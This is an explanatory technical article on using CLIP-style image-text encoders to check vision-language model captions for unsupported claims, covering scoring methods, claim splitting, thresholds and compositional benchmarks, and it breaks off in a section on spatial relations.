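# Run-time verifiers that use a CLIP-style encoder to check what vision-language models say about an image

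## What a run-time image-text verifier does

A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. The text is usually fluent, but it sometimes mentions an object that is not in the image or gives the wrong colour or number. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, though "unsupported claims" is a plainer name. A run-time verifier is a separate model that compares the text from the first model, the generator, with the image before the user reads it. Many verifiers use an image-text encoder like CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. The encoder turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are.

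Suppose a photograph shows a man at a kitchen table with a laptop, and a grey cat on the windowsill behind him. The generator writes, "A man sits at a kitchen table with a laptop. A grey cat lies on the windowsill. A bowl of fruit stands next to the laptop." There is no bowl in the photograph. The system splits the description into claims that can be checked separately: a man is at the table, a laptop is on the table, a cat is on the windowsill, the cat is grey, and a bowl of fruit is next to the laptop. The verifier encodes the photograph once and each claim once, and gives the claims similarity scores of, say, 0.229, 0.236, 0.204, 0.181 and 0.193, respectively. If the system removes every claim that scores below 0.200, it correctly removes the bowl but also removes the cat's colour, which was right. The user gets a shorter description with no errors. Verifiers are hard to build largely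 because scores like these lie close together, and a false claim can score higher than a true one.

### How the bowl gets into the text

A current generator has three parts. In the models that the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes, a vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a small "merger" network compresses each two-by-two block of these into one visual token, and a large language model writes the answer. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains the joint between picture and text in the preceding Qwen2.5-VL models: the image vectors simply enter the language model's context, in the same way as the vector for any word. The language model then produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Write *v* for the image vectors, *x* for the request and *y* for the text so far. The model computes a raw score *z*, called a logit, for every token *w* in its vocabulary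 and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w \mid v, x, y) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_{w'} \exp(z_{w'})}$$

The image is one of several influences on *z*. After the words "A bowl of", "fruit" is a likely continuation whatever the photograph shows, and the formula doesn't separate visual evidence from patterns learned from text.

A model can describe what is likely from language alone instead of what the image shows, and captioning systems did this before today's vision-language models. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) examined a caption that added a fork to a plate of food with broccoli. A language model without access to the image ranked "fork" first for that position, while a classifier that used only the image did not have it among its top predictions. The captioning systems that named more false objects also tended to make this kind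 of language-driven error. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the generator LLaVA-1.5 outputs "seven" when shown Snow White with six dwarfs, and gives the same answer without the image. *NoLan* also compared LLaVA-1.5's output probabilities with and without the image on yes/no questions about whether an object was present. The average difference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero for identical distributions), was 1.20 when the model answered correctly and 0.46 when it answered wrongly.

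Newer generators have the same weakness. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar subjects, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas-like logo, and the leading models of the time counted correctly in 17.05% of cases on average. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill the blank in sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", where the picture shows the women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball. They picked out the cases in which Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, gave the same wrong word with the image as without it. When asked separately whether the right thing was in the picture, the model correctly said yes in 92.9% of these cases. When asked about the misleading alternative, it correctly said no in only 16.1%. Some of that gap may come from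 a tendency to agree, since the answer to the first kind of question is always yes and the answer to the second is always no. But that tendency does not seem to explain all of it, because the model correctly said no to the second kind of question in 59.8% of the cases where the image did correct the wrong word.

If the visual information is present and the language part overrides it, a separate encoder that writes no text ought to catch the error. Ren and colleagues tested something close to this on the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong. They used its CLIP encoder alone to compare the image with the phrase "A photo of [object]", and got the right answer in 83% of cases. However, a verifier has to reject absent objects, and the experiment is poor evidence that the encoder can do this. Precision was 83.7% and recall 98.3%. If "present" counts as the positive answer, as is usual on this benchmark,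 these figures imply that the object was there in about four-fifths of the cases, and that the encoder rejected only about 15% of the objects that were absent. Answering "present" every time would have scored almost 82%.

### How the encoder learns to score

A CLIP-style encoder is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, each of which outputs a vector of the same length (512 numbers in the small version called ViT-B/32). The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector *v* and the text vector *c*:

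$$\cos(v, c) = \frac{v \cdot c}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. At each step the networks receive a batch of *N* pairs, and the training program computes the cosine of every image with every text. With *N* at 32,768, that gives 32,768 true pairings and more than a billion false ones. Training pushes the cosines of the true pairings up and the others down, through what is known as a softmax loss. For image *i* it is

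$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(t \cos(v_i, c_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(t \cos(v_i, c_j))}$$

where *t* is a multiplier that the program learns along with the networks. A second term does the same for each text across all images, and the loss averages the two.

In effect, the model answers a multiple-choice question with 32,768 options for each image. The loss depends only on differences between cosines, so adding the same amount to every cosine in the batch leaves it unchanged. Training therefore sets no absolute level above which a text is true of an image. Small differences can have a large effect, however. Radford and colleagues capped *t* at 100. At that value, the cat's cosine in the kitchen example, which is 0.011 higher than the bowl's, makes the cat three times as probable in a choice between the two.

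Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the multiple-choice question with a separate yes/no question for every pairing. Their encoder, SigLIP, gives image *i* and text *j* a probability of belonging together:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(t \cos(v_i, c_j) + b))}$$

The loss is −log *p* for a true pairing and −log(1 − *p*) for a false one. The offset *b*, also learned, starts at −10 because false pairings vastly outnumber true ones, so the model should start by giving every pairing a low probability. Zhai and colleagues wanted more efficient training, which the sigmoid loss allows because the loss for each pairing doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. They found it clearly better with batches under about 16,000 and about equal with large ones.

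SigLIP is useful for a verifier because it gives a single claim a meaningful score without needing other claims for comparison. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) points out that this score is a yes/no probability for each image-text pair, so the scores do not add up to one across a set of classes. People who use SigLIP to choose among classes therefore typically apply a softmax anyway, according to *BiCLIP* (2026). However, the score is not the probability that a claim is true. Training with either CLIP's or SigLIP's loss teaches the encoder to tell an image's own caption from the captions of other images in the batch, most of which describe quite different scenes. A claim that there is a bowl of fruit on the table can therefore score well against a photograph of a kitchen even if there is no fruit, because it is far closer to the photograph than a caption about a ski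 slope would be.

The use of the cosine as a measure of textual quality goes back to Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*. Earlier measures mostly compared a machine's caption with captions that people had written for the same picture. CLIPScore needs only the picture and the caption:

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(v, c), 0)$$

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the scores. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4 and wanted a scale from 0 to 1, so the bowl's 0.193 becomes 0.48 and the order of positive scores stays the same. (Later papers often use the name CLIPScore for the cosine itself.) They also tested pairs of captions that differed in one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher in 87.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That is encouraging, but comparing two captions for one image is easier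 than the run-time task, where there may be only one claim to score. Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024), in *Seeing is Believing*, applied the cosine to the run-time task. They scored single sentences from three generators, then used the score to choose among candidate sentences during generation. They also found that later sentences in a description mention absent objects more often.

### What the system can do with a score

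The system can act on a score in four ways. One is re-scoring, which means choosing among alternatives. If the generator offers "a bowl of fruit", "a mug" and "a notebook" as the thing beside the laptop, the system keeps whichever fits the image best. *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues, 2026) does this word by word. At each step, its method takes the generator's ten most likely tokens, keeps those that a lexical database lists as physical objects, scores "a photo of [word]" for each, and blends the result with the generator's own logits. CLIP gets more weight when the generator's probabilities are spread out. On LLaVA-1.5, 14.3% of captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 19.5% for ordinary beam search, a standard way of picking likely word sequences.

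A veto removes a claim whose score falls below a threshold, as happened to the bowl. Abstention returns no answer, or no claims, because none passed. Deferral sends a claim, or the whole case, to a person. Re-scoring needs only the order of the scores, which softmax training provides, but if every candidate is false, it will pick the highest-scoring false one. Vetoes and abstention need an absolute threshold, and deferral usually needs one too, to identify doubtful claims. The encoder's training does not provide this threshold, so it has to be set some other way.

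### Measuring how well it works

The table below adds a second photograph, of a woman cycling past a bakery with two pigeons on the pavement. The generator's description also mentions a bus and a traffic light, neither of which is in the photograph. The scores are invented, but their averages, 0.211 for true claims and 0.191 for unsupported ones, match those that *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) reports for a CLIP verifier on claims from LLaVA-1.5.

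| Claim | Photograph | Similarity score | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a laptop on the table | Kitchen | 0.236 | Yes |
| There is a man at the table | Kitchen | 0.229 | Yes |
| There is a woman on a bicycle | Street | 0.224 | Yes |
| There is a bakery | Street | 0.215 | Yes |
| There is a bus behind the woman | Street | 0.209 | No |
| There is a cat on the windowsill | Kitchen | 0.204 | Yes |
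| There is a bowl of fruit next to the laptop | Kitchen | 0.193 | No |
| There are two pigeons | Street | 0.188 | Yes |
| The cat is grey | Kitchen | 0.181 | Yes |
| There is a traffic light | Street | 0.171 | No |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Seven true and three unsupported claims make 21 pairs. Four true claims score above the bus, five above the bowl and all seven above the traffic light, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing scores but doesn't show how any particular cut-off will perform.

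The threshold affects both coverage, the share of claims that the system releases, and selective risk, the share of released claims that are unsupported. With no threshold, coverage is 1.0 and selective risk is 0.30. A threshold of 0.200 releases six claims, including the unsupported one about the bus, for a coverage of 0.6 and a risk of 0.17. A threshold of 0.210 reduces the risk to zero, but it releases only four claims and withholds three true ones.

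A stricter threshold does not always lower the risk. Raising it from 0.185 to 0.190 deletes the claim about the pigeons, which are real, and the risk rises from 2/8 to 2/7. Atabuzzaman and colleagues, who use conformal methods to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee, note this complication. They count a response with no surviving claims as having zero risk. A verifier that deletes every claim therefore gets a perfect score, so selective risk is not very informative unless coverage is reported with it.

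Papers often report another pair of measures, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from the 2018 study by Rohrbach and colleagues. CHAIRi is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and CHAIRs is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. The kitchen description mentions a man, a table, a laptop, a cat and a bowl, one of which is absent, so its CHAIRi is 1/5. Its CHAIRs is 1 because it is a single caption and contains an error. Rohrbach and colleagues determined which objects were in each picture by combining the object labels and human captions from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. They used a list of synonyms to map words such as "player" to one of 80 object types.

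CHAIR therefore works only on annotated images, after the fact, and it cannot detect a wrong colour for the cat. CHAIRs also depends on length, since a longer description is more likely to contain at least one mistake. Rohrbach and colleagues found an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions from 2018 systems, which were mostly single short sentences. The protocol in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, so figures from the two settings are not comparable.

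### Why use a small encoder

The main reason to use a CLIP-style encoder as the verifier is that it needs little compute. The image network of ViT-B/32 has 86 million parameters, and the base text network that Radford and colleagues describe has 63 million, while Qwen3-VL models have from 2 billion to 235 billion. The verifier encodes the image once, and each claim then needs one short pass through the text network and one cosine similarity. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card. In *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, Oh and Hwang (2025) scored each sentence and every noun in it. The encoder handles all these texts in one batch, so the only extra time they report is for the parser that finds the nouns. Even when Tamjidi and colleagues checked the output word by word, generation slowed only from 0.72 to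 0.59 items a second.

The other reason is that a veto needs only the image and the finished text, so it can check the output of a commercial generator whose weights are secret. Word-level re-scoring also needs the generator's logits. Atabuzzaman and colleagues object that an external verifier is another component to install and maintain, and they prefer signals from the generator itself.

A verifier may share an image encoder with the model it checks, so both could miss details that the encoder loses. According to *Counting Circuits* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder and Qwen3-VL 8B uses one from the SigLIP family. Even so, Deng and colleagues reduced errors when they reused the generator's own CLIP model as the verifier.

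## Splitting the output into claims and scoring each one

A CLIP-style encoder returns one score for whatever text it receives, so the builder of a verifier must decide how much text to score at a time. The unit can be the generator's whole answer, a sentence, a noun phrase, a single object word or an atomic claim (a short statement that asserts one thing). The table shows how this choice affects the scoring of the kitchen description, in which only the mention of a bowl of fruit is false. The claim scores are those used earlier, and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

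| Unit | Illustrative similarity scores |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | All three sentences 0.262; the same answer without the bowl sentence 0.259 |
| Sentence | Man at a kitchen table with a laptop 0.251; grey cat on the windowsill 0.212; bowl of fruit next to the laptop 0.221 |
| Noun phrase | A grey cat 0.201; a bowl of fruit 0.187 |
| Object word | Laptop 0.226; kitchen 0.220; table 0.214; man 0.205; cat 0.198; windowsill 0.189; bowl 0.183; fruit 0.176 |
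| Atomic claim | Laptop on the table 0.236; man at the table 0.229; cat on the windowsill 0.204; bowl of fruit next to the laptop 0.193; the cat is grey 0.181 |

If the system scores the whole answer at once, it can only accept or reject everything, and in this example the false sentence slightly raises the score. If it scores each sentence separately, the bowl sentence scores higher than the cat sentence because it also mentions the laptop, which is in the image. Any threshold that removes the bowl sentence therefore also removes the cat sentence.

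Object words do better in this example, since a threshold of 0.185 removes "bowl" and "fruit" and keeps everything else. But they don't check the cat's colour or any object's position. If the generator had said the cat was on the table, both words would still pass. A noun phrase keeps the colour with the cat, though a low score doesn't show whether the colour or the animal is wrong. Atomic claims cover colour and position separately, and a mistaken veto removes only one detail. However, something has to write the claims, and it can make mistakes.

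### Why long texts hide errors

The text encoder compresses the whole text into one vector. As a rough model, suppose this vector is the average of ten equally important details. Atabuzzaman and colleagues measured an average score gap of 0.020 between true and unsupported claims, so replacing one true detail with a false one would lower the score by only about 0.002.

Real encoders do not simply average, and adding a false detail can raise the score. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, added one plausible but false detail to each of a set of short, correct image descriptions and checked the test cases by hand. On 509 comparisons with COCO photographs, CLIP scored the correct, shorter text higher only 34.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did so 40.2% of the time when the addition was a false object or attribute, and 27.8% when it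 was a false relation, such as saying that elephants are standing away from a log when they are near it. Length may explain some of this, because short phrases tend to score lower whether or not they are true. Either way, a high score for a long sentence is weak evidence that every part of it is right.

Whole answers can also be too long for the text encoder. CLIP's accepts at most 77 tokens, about three or four sentences, and SigLIP's accepts 64. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) lists four collections of detailed image descriptions with average lengths between 131 and 174 tokens. If the system cuts such a description to fit, the text after the cut doesn't affect the score. Deng and colleagues found that later sentences more often mention objects that aren't in the image, so the discarded text is likely to be the part that most needs checking.

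The position of information in the text matters even within the length limit. Lavoie and colleagues took the first two sentences of long captions and put copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. This made the encoders worse at matching captions to images, although the informative text was unchanged and still fitted. The drop was especially large for SigLIP and its successor SigLIP 2. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, likewise found that CLIP's text encoder gives more weight to the object mentioned first. A longer text window only partly fixes the problem. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) found that Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions, still favours the beginning of the text. Scoring each claim as its own short text avoids truncation and most of the position effect.

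### Splitting and its errors

A conventional grammar parser can quickly find the nouns in a sentence, but splitting it into claims usually takes a language model. For example, the model has to rewrite "A grey cat lies on the windowsill" as "There is a cat on the windowsill" and "The cat is grey". This rewriting can introduce errors unrelated to the image or the encoder.

Pronouns are a simple case. If the splitter copies "He is wearing glasses" unchanged, the encoder has no information about who "he" is, and any man with glasses in the picture may raise the score. Splitting can also remove context. "A poster of a dog hangs on the wall" may become "There is a dog", which is false although the original was true. Compound statements are harder to split. "Two pigeons stand beside a parked bicycle" includes a number, two kinds of object, a position and the fact that nobody is riding. A splitter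 that returns only "There are pigeons" and "There is a bicycle" omits most of the details that could be wrong, so both claims may pass even if the original sentence is false.

Splitting errors are common enough to matter. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025) used a language model to split captions into objects, attributes and relations. Each test item has two images and two captions, typically with the same words in a different arrangement, such as "a black cat and a white dog" and "a white cat and a black dog". On one benchmark, 59% of the items that their best encoder got wrong had faulty text segments. The language model had left out an object, attribute or relation, had invented one, or had produced different numbers of segments for the two captions. This percentage covers only the failures, so the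 error rate over all captions could be much lower. Letting the language model see both captions at once gave better segments and raised the score by 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the encoder, which suggests that bad splitting was one source of error among several.

Finer splitting isn't always better. Miranda and colleagues got their best overall results when each segment kept an object together with all its attributes, and worse results when they added object words on their own. They attribute this to the encoders' training on descriptive captions, which tends to give short segments lower similarities. But their aim was to match captions with images. When a verifier vetoes a segment because one part is false, it also discards the true details in that segment, and a richer segment has more of them to lose. A reasonable compromise is to write each claim as a short but complete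 caption that names its subject, and to link it to the original sentence so that the system can delete or repair the right words.

### Adding noun scores to the caption score

Oh and Hwang's fine-grained CLIPScore, or F-CLIPScore, is the average of the scores for a sentence *s* and each of its *N* nouns *n*:

$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s) = \frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N + 1}$$

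Oh and Hwang tested it on OHD-Caps, a benchmark in which the verifier must pick the one caption without a false object. The method raised the accuracy of an unmodified CLIP ViT-L from 22.6% to 62.2% on COCO images and from 12.4% to 46.6% on images from nocaps, which has a wider range of objects. The encoder evidently held information about the objects that the sentence score did not reflect.

The kitchen example shows that averaging in noun scores can penalize a false detail, but also a true one. "A man sits at a kitchen table with a laptop" scores 0.251 as a sentence, and averaging in its four nouns gives 0.223. Suppose that adding "and a bowl of fruit", which is false, raises the sentence score to 0.256. The plain score now ranks the false caption higher, but "bowl" and "fruit" pull its average down to 0.211, so F-CLIPScore ranks the true one higher. If the addition is instead "near a cat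 on a windowsill", which is true and raises the sentence score to 0.264, the average still falls to 0.217 because "cat" and "windowsill" score lower than the original sentence did.

If single nouns generally score lower than sentences, F-CLIPScore favours captions with fewer nouns, whether or not they are accurate. Oh and Hwang observed that the original CLIP tended to pick captions with extra, false objects. A preference for fewer nouns would correct that error, so it may account for some of the gain on OHD-Caps. A run-time system can avoid this bias by checking each noun's score separately instead of averaging, but it then needs a threshold for noun scores, which Oh and Hwang do not provide.

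### Tracing a low score to single words

Nam, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, leave the sentence whole and work out which words lower its score. Their method, CLIP4DM, uses the text encoder's attention maps. These are tables of weights that set how much each token draws on every other token, and each layer has several of them, called heads. The method first computes the cosine between image and caption. It then calculates how the cosine would change if each weight grew slightly (the gradient), multiplies that by the weight itself, and averages over *H* heads and *L* layers:

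$$R = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\partial \cos(v, c)}{\partial A_l^h} \odot A_l^h$$

Here *A* is one attention map and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Nam and colleagues use the last three layers. The encoder takes its text vector from the position of the end-of-text token, so they read off the row of *R* for that token, which gives a value for every token in the caption. A word gets the average of its tokens' values. Earlier methods of this kind threw negative values away, whereas CLIP4DM treats them as signs of a mismatch and flags words below a small negative threshold, usually −0.00005. (Nam and colleagues also combine the flagged values with the cosine into a score for the whole caption. They call it F-CLIPScore too, but it is unrelated to Oh and Hwang's average.)

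CLIP4DM is good at finding the wrong word in a caption that has exactly one. On FOIL, a benchmark that replaces one noun in a COCO caption with a similar one, it found 73.2% of the wrong words with ViT-B/32 and 83.6% with the much larger ViT-H/14. ALOHa, a slower method that combines several models and needs human reference captions, found 40.0%. A simpler way to use the same encoder is to delete each word in turn and look for the largest rise in the score. On the nocaps version of the benchmark, this simpler method found 56.6% of the wrong words, compared with 71.6% for CLIP4DM, and took about ten times as long.

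Results on real model output were much weaker. Nam and colleagues also tested CLIP4DM on HAT, a set of 400 machine-written captions in which people had marked the errors. It located an error in 19.3% of cases with ViT-B/32 and 34.8% with ViT-H/14. Its combined score was slightly worse than plain CLIPScore at detecting whether a caption contained any error.

The threshold is also a problem. On a set of prompts and computer-generated images with word-level labels, the larger encoder with a threshold of −0.00005 caught 23.1% of the mismatched words, but more than half the words it flagged did match the image. A looser threshold of −0.00001 caught 51.6%, but nearly two-thirds of its flags were false alarms. CLIP4DM was also better on nouns than on adjectives, and worst on numbers. It looks more useful for suggesting which words to re-examine than for deleting words automatically.

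### The wording of a claim and the area of the image

People who use CLIP to classify images usually put the class name into a template such as "a photo of a ...", which makes the text look more like the captions in the training data (*UMFC*, 2024). Nam and colleagues, following Hessel and colleagues, start the text with "A photo depicts". The template changes the scores, so a system should use the same one for every claim and for the labelled examples used to set its threshold. The filler experiment by Lavoie and colleagues is a reason to keep templates short and to test them on each encoder, particularly SigLIP. Whatever the template, the encoder gives some words more weight than others. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) found that CLIP relies mainly on the overall label and makes little use of details such as "blue eyes", so the score for "a photo of a grey cat" mostly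 reflects whether the image shows a cat.

The image side has a similar problem, because the encoder also compresses the whole picture into one vector. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed encoders photographs of an object with a table or chair and offered four descriptions: the object alone, the furniture alone, both together, or a distractor. CLIP ViT-B/32 correctly chose "both" 62.9% of the time when the object was on top of the furniture, near the centre of the picture, but only 31.9% when it was beside or under it. SigLIP fell from 97.1% to 69.6%. In artificial images of a single object, accuracy was also lower away from the centre when size was held fixed, and lower for small objects than for large ones. For CLIP models that pool the image into a summary token, Chew and colleagues traced the loss to the pooling step, since other tokens still carried information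 about the off-centre object.

Standard preprocessing can crop an object out of the image. It shrinks the image until the shorter side matches the encoder's input size, then keeps only the central square, which cuts a third of the width from a 3:2 landscape photograph. If a cat on a windowsill is near the edge, it may be cropped out, and a verifier with veto power would then delete a true claim about it.

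One remedy is to score claims against smaller parts of the image. Miranda and colleagues cut each image into 270 overlapping crops, found the best-scoring crop for each text segment and averaged those scores. On their 427 natural development items, CLIP made all four image-caption choices correctly for 11.2% of items without either method, 12.1% with text segments alone and 26.2% with segments and crops. Guessing would give 16.7%.

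These results support crops less strongly than they appear to, because most of the benefit on the natural test sets came from choosing the right image for a caption, while a verifier has one image and needs to judge texts. When the task was to choose the right text for an image, the method lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons across three encoders and two test sets. Crops also remove information about size, because a small object fills its crop just as a large one does. Taking the best of 270 scores makes a chance match with a false claim more likely, so a threshold set on whole images no longer applies. Crops seem most worthwhile for claims about small or off-centre objects, where the whole-image score is least reliable.

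### Relative and absolute scores

In most of the successes above, the verifier uses relative scores. It compares several texts for the same image and picks the best, or it looks for the worst word in a caption. To veto a claim, the verifier needs an absolute score, one that means roughly the same thing for every claim and image.

The two are easy to confuse because CLIP's output often appears as percentages. *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes* (2021) compared the labels "person" and "resort" for a picture of people at a resort, and CLIP gave them 96% and 3%. Both labels are correct, so a system that rejected every label under 50% would wrongly reject "resort". The percentages show only that "person" fits better, and at CLIP's usual multiplier of 100 they correspond to a cosine difference of about 0.035.

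Raw cosines avoid the forced competition, but they depend on the scene as well as the object. According to *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), CLIP's score for an object stays above zero even when the image shows only a background, and training strengthens the link between objects and the scenes in which they often occur. The scores also depend on the form of the text. In the table at the start of this section, a threshold of 0.200 works tolerably well for the claims, but for object words it would delete the cat and the windowsill along with the bowl.

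Scoring the sentence with and without the doubtful detail, and vetoing the detail if the score is higher without it, is an unreliable way around this with plain CLIP. The half-truth experiment is close to a direct test of that rule, which would have caught only 34.0% of the false additions.

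## Which kinds of error the similarity score misses

Similarity scores catch some kinds of false claim much better than others, largely because of how the encoder is trained. For example, a training batch might include a photograph captioned "a grey cat beside a black laptop". The other captions in the batch mostly describe other scenes, so detecting a cat and a laptop is nearly always enough to match the caption to its photograph. The caption "a black cat beside a grey laptop" almost never appears in the same batch, so the encoder isn't penalized for giving both captions nearly the same vector. Training encourages the encoder to represent a detail only if it helps to distinguish a caption from the others in the batch. Nouns usually help, but word order, numbers and "not" rarely do.

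### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known early test is Winoground, from 2022. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The text score counts items where the model picks the right caption for both images, the image score counts items where it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score counts items where it does both. Guessing gives 25% on the text and image scores and 16.7% on the group score, while people get 85.5% on the group score. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 22 encoders on Winoground, and all scored below chance on the group score. CLIP ViT-B/32 got 7.5%, and the largest SigLIP 2 model tested got 15.2%.

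Winoground is small, and some of its items are hard for other reasons, such as needing common sense. ARO is a benchmark of more than 58,000 items, each with one photograph and a caption that is altered by rule. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) lists ARO scores for SDS-CLIP, a retrained version of CLIP. It scored 53% on relations and 62% on attributes, where guessing gives 50%, and 29% on word order, where guessing gives 20%. But ARO's rules often produce nonsense, such as the false caption "The park is playing in the boy", which a reader can reject without seeing the picture.

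*SugarCrepe* (2023) tried to fix this by having ChatGPT write more fluent false captions and then filtering them to remove clues in the text. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025), Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues argue that the fix failed. They trained a captioning model and tested it on the captions alone, with no image. It picked the true caption 82.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for CLIP with the image. A text model that SugarCrepe had used as a filter scored only 52.7%, but another, Flan-T5-XL, scored 79.5%, so the filtering had removed only the clues that the filter could detect.

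Text-only models can solve many SugarCrepe items, so a high score is weak evidence that an encoder checks the image. CLIP's low scores still show a weakness, because it failed on items that text-only models could solve. How much the textual clues matter depends on the type of error. When the false caption replaces an object, CLIP scores 90.9% and the best text-only model 71.6%, so CLIP must be using the image. When the false caption swaps two attributes, CLIP scores only 64.0% and the best text-only model 78.8%. A verifier can't rely on textual clues, because a generator's false claims tend to be fluent and plausible.

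Delisle and Perona's own benchmark makes these clues useless by changing the picture as well as the caption. CompoSET has 1,776 pairs of AI-generated images that differ in one detail, such as the colour of a tin, with a caption for each. To pass the caption half of an item, an encoder must satisfy both of these conditions, where *s* is the similarity score, *c* a caption and *i* an image:

$$s(c_1, i_1) > s(c_2, i_1) \quad \text{and} \quad s(c_2, i_2) > s(c_1, i_2)$$

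The best of the 22 encoders, again the largest SigLIP 2, passed 24.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its group score was 13.9%, although it scored 84.3% on SugarCrepe. CompoSET is a harsh test because the edits change only about 8% of the pixels on average and the scenes are crowded. A verifier may do better on ordinary photographs with more obvious errors.

Encoders could score far below chance because their similarity scores don't depend on the detail in the image. An encoder that always scores the first caption higher gets one of the two comparisons right on every item but never passes one. This explanation is simpler than Delisle and Perona's, which is that encoders systematically score the wrong caption higher. The CompoSET figures below are group scores, for which guessing gives 16.7%.

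### Object presence

CLIP most easily tells apart captions that name different objects, such as "There is a dog on the sofa" and "There is a cat on the sofa", because the captions it sees in training can mostly be distinguished by their object names. Consistent with this, it scores 90.9% on SugarCrepe when the false caption replaces an object. It scores only 77.2% when the false caption adds an object, which is closer to the error a generator makes when it describes a bowl of fruit that isn't on the kitchen table. An added object usually suits the scene, as the bowl does, and this can raise the false caption's score.

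Small objects in crowded scenes are harder to check. On CompoSET's object swaps, the largest SigLIP 2 model scores 29.7% and CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 5.9%.

### Attributes and what they belong to

A wrong colour is fairly easy to detect if that colour doesn't appear elsewhere in the picture. Kargi and colleagues report that CLIP and its variants score 84% to 93% on ColorFoil, which replaces the colour word in a caption. Other properties are harder to check. On CompoSET, the largest SigLIP 2 scores 36.2% for a changed colour, 13.7% for a changed material and 1.0% for changed transparency.

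The cat and laptop example at the start of this section shows a different problem. Both colours are in the picture, but the caption attaches them to the wrong objects. The same SigLIP 2 model falls to 3.5% when the caption swaps colours, and 21 of the 22 encoders score 5.8% or less. The exception is DreamLIP, which reaches 18.6%. Its training pairs each image with several short captions taken from a detailed description, which may teach it more than a list of objects and colours. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) found a smaller drop for the original SigLIP on SugarCrepe, from 86.7% for replaced attributes to 71.5% for swapped ones, though the score for swapped attributes is still below what the text-only models achieved.

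Even when the output is split into atomic claims, "The cat is black" can score well because of a black laptop elsewhere in the image. Cropping helps more, since a crop around the cat leaves out the laptop. Using text segments and crops, Miranda and colleagues raised CLIP's group score on controlled colour items from 1.2% to 57.4%. The score rose only from 0.5% to 7.8% for material and from 0.5% to 6.5% for size, which crops tend to hide.

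Splitting does help when a caption contains many details. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, built captions from labelled objects, attributes and relations, then changed one detail at a time. They compared how often an encoder preferred the true caption to all its altered versions with how often it got every detail right when each had its own short caption. For captions with objects and attributes, SigLIP 2 did 12.7 percentage points better with the short captions. That is notable because guessing favours the long caption: with five details, a guesser succeeds one time in six on the long caption and one time in 32 on the five short ones. (CE-CLIP, an encoder that had trained on deliberately difficult false captions, did better with the long ones.)

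Gandhi and colleagues also found that each extra attribute in a caption lowered SigLIP 2's accuracy at spotting a wrong attribute by about three points. Extra objects did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it. A claim should therefore name its object and perhaps a neighbouring object, but include only one attribute if possible.

### Spatial relations

The encoder can match "a mug on a table" to its photograph without using the word "on", because mugs are rarely under tables, so training on such pairs does little to teach it what prepositions mean. The What's Up benchmark tests understanding of prepositions with photographs of two objects in different arrangements. Delisle and Perona had CLIP ViT-B/32 choose between the true preposition and its opposite. It was correct in 90.7% of cases when the answer was "left of", 11.2% when it was "right of", 92.2% when it was "on" and 22.3% when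 it was "under".

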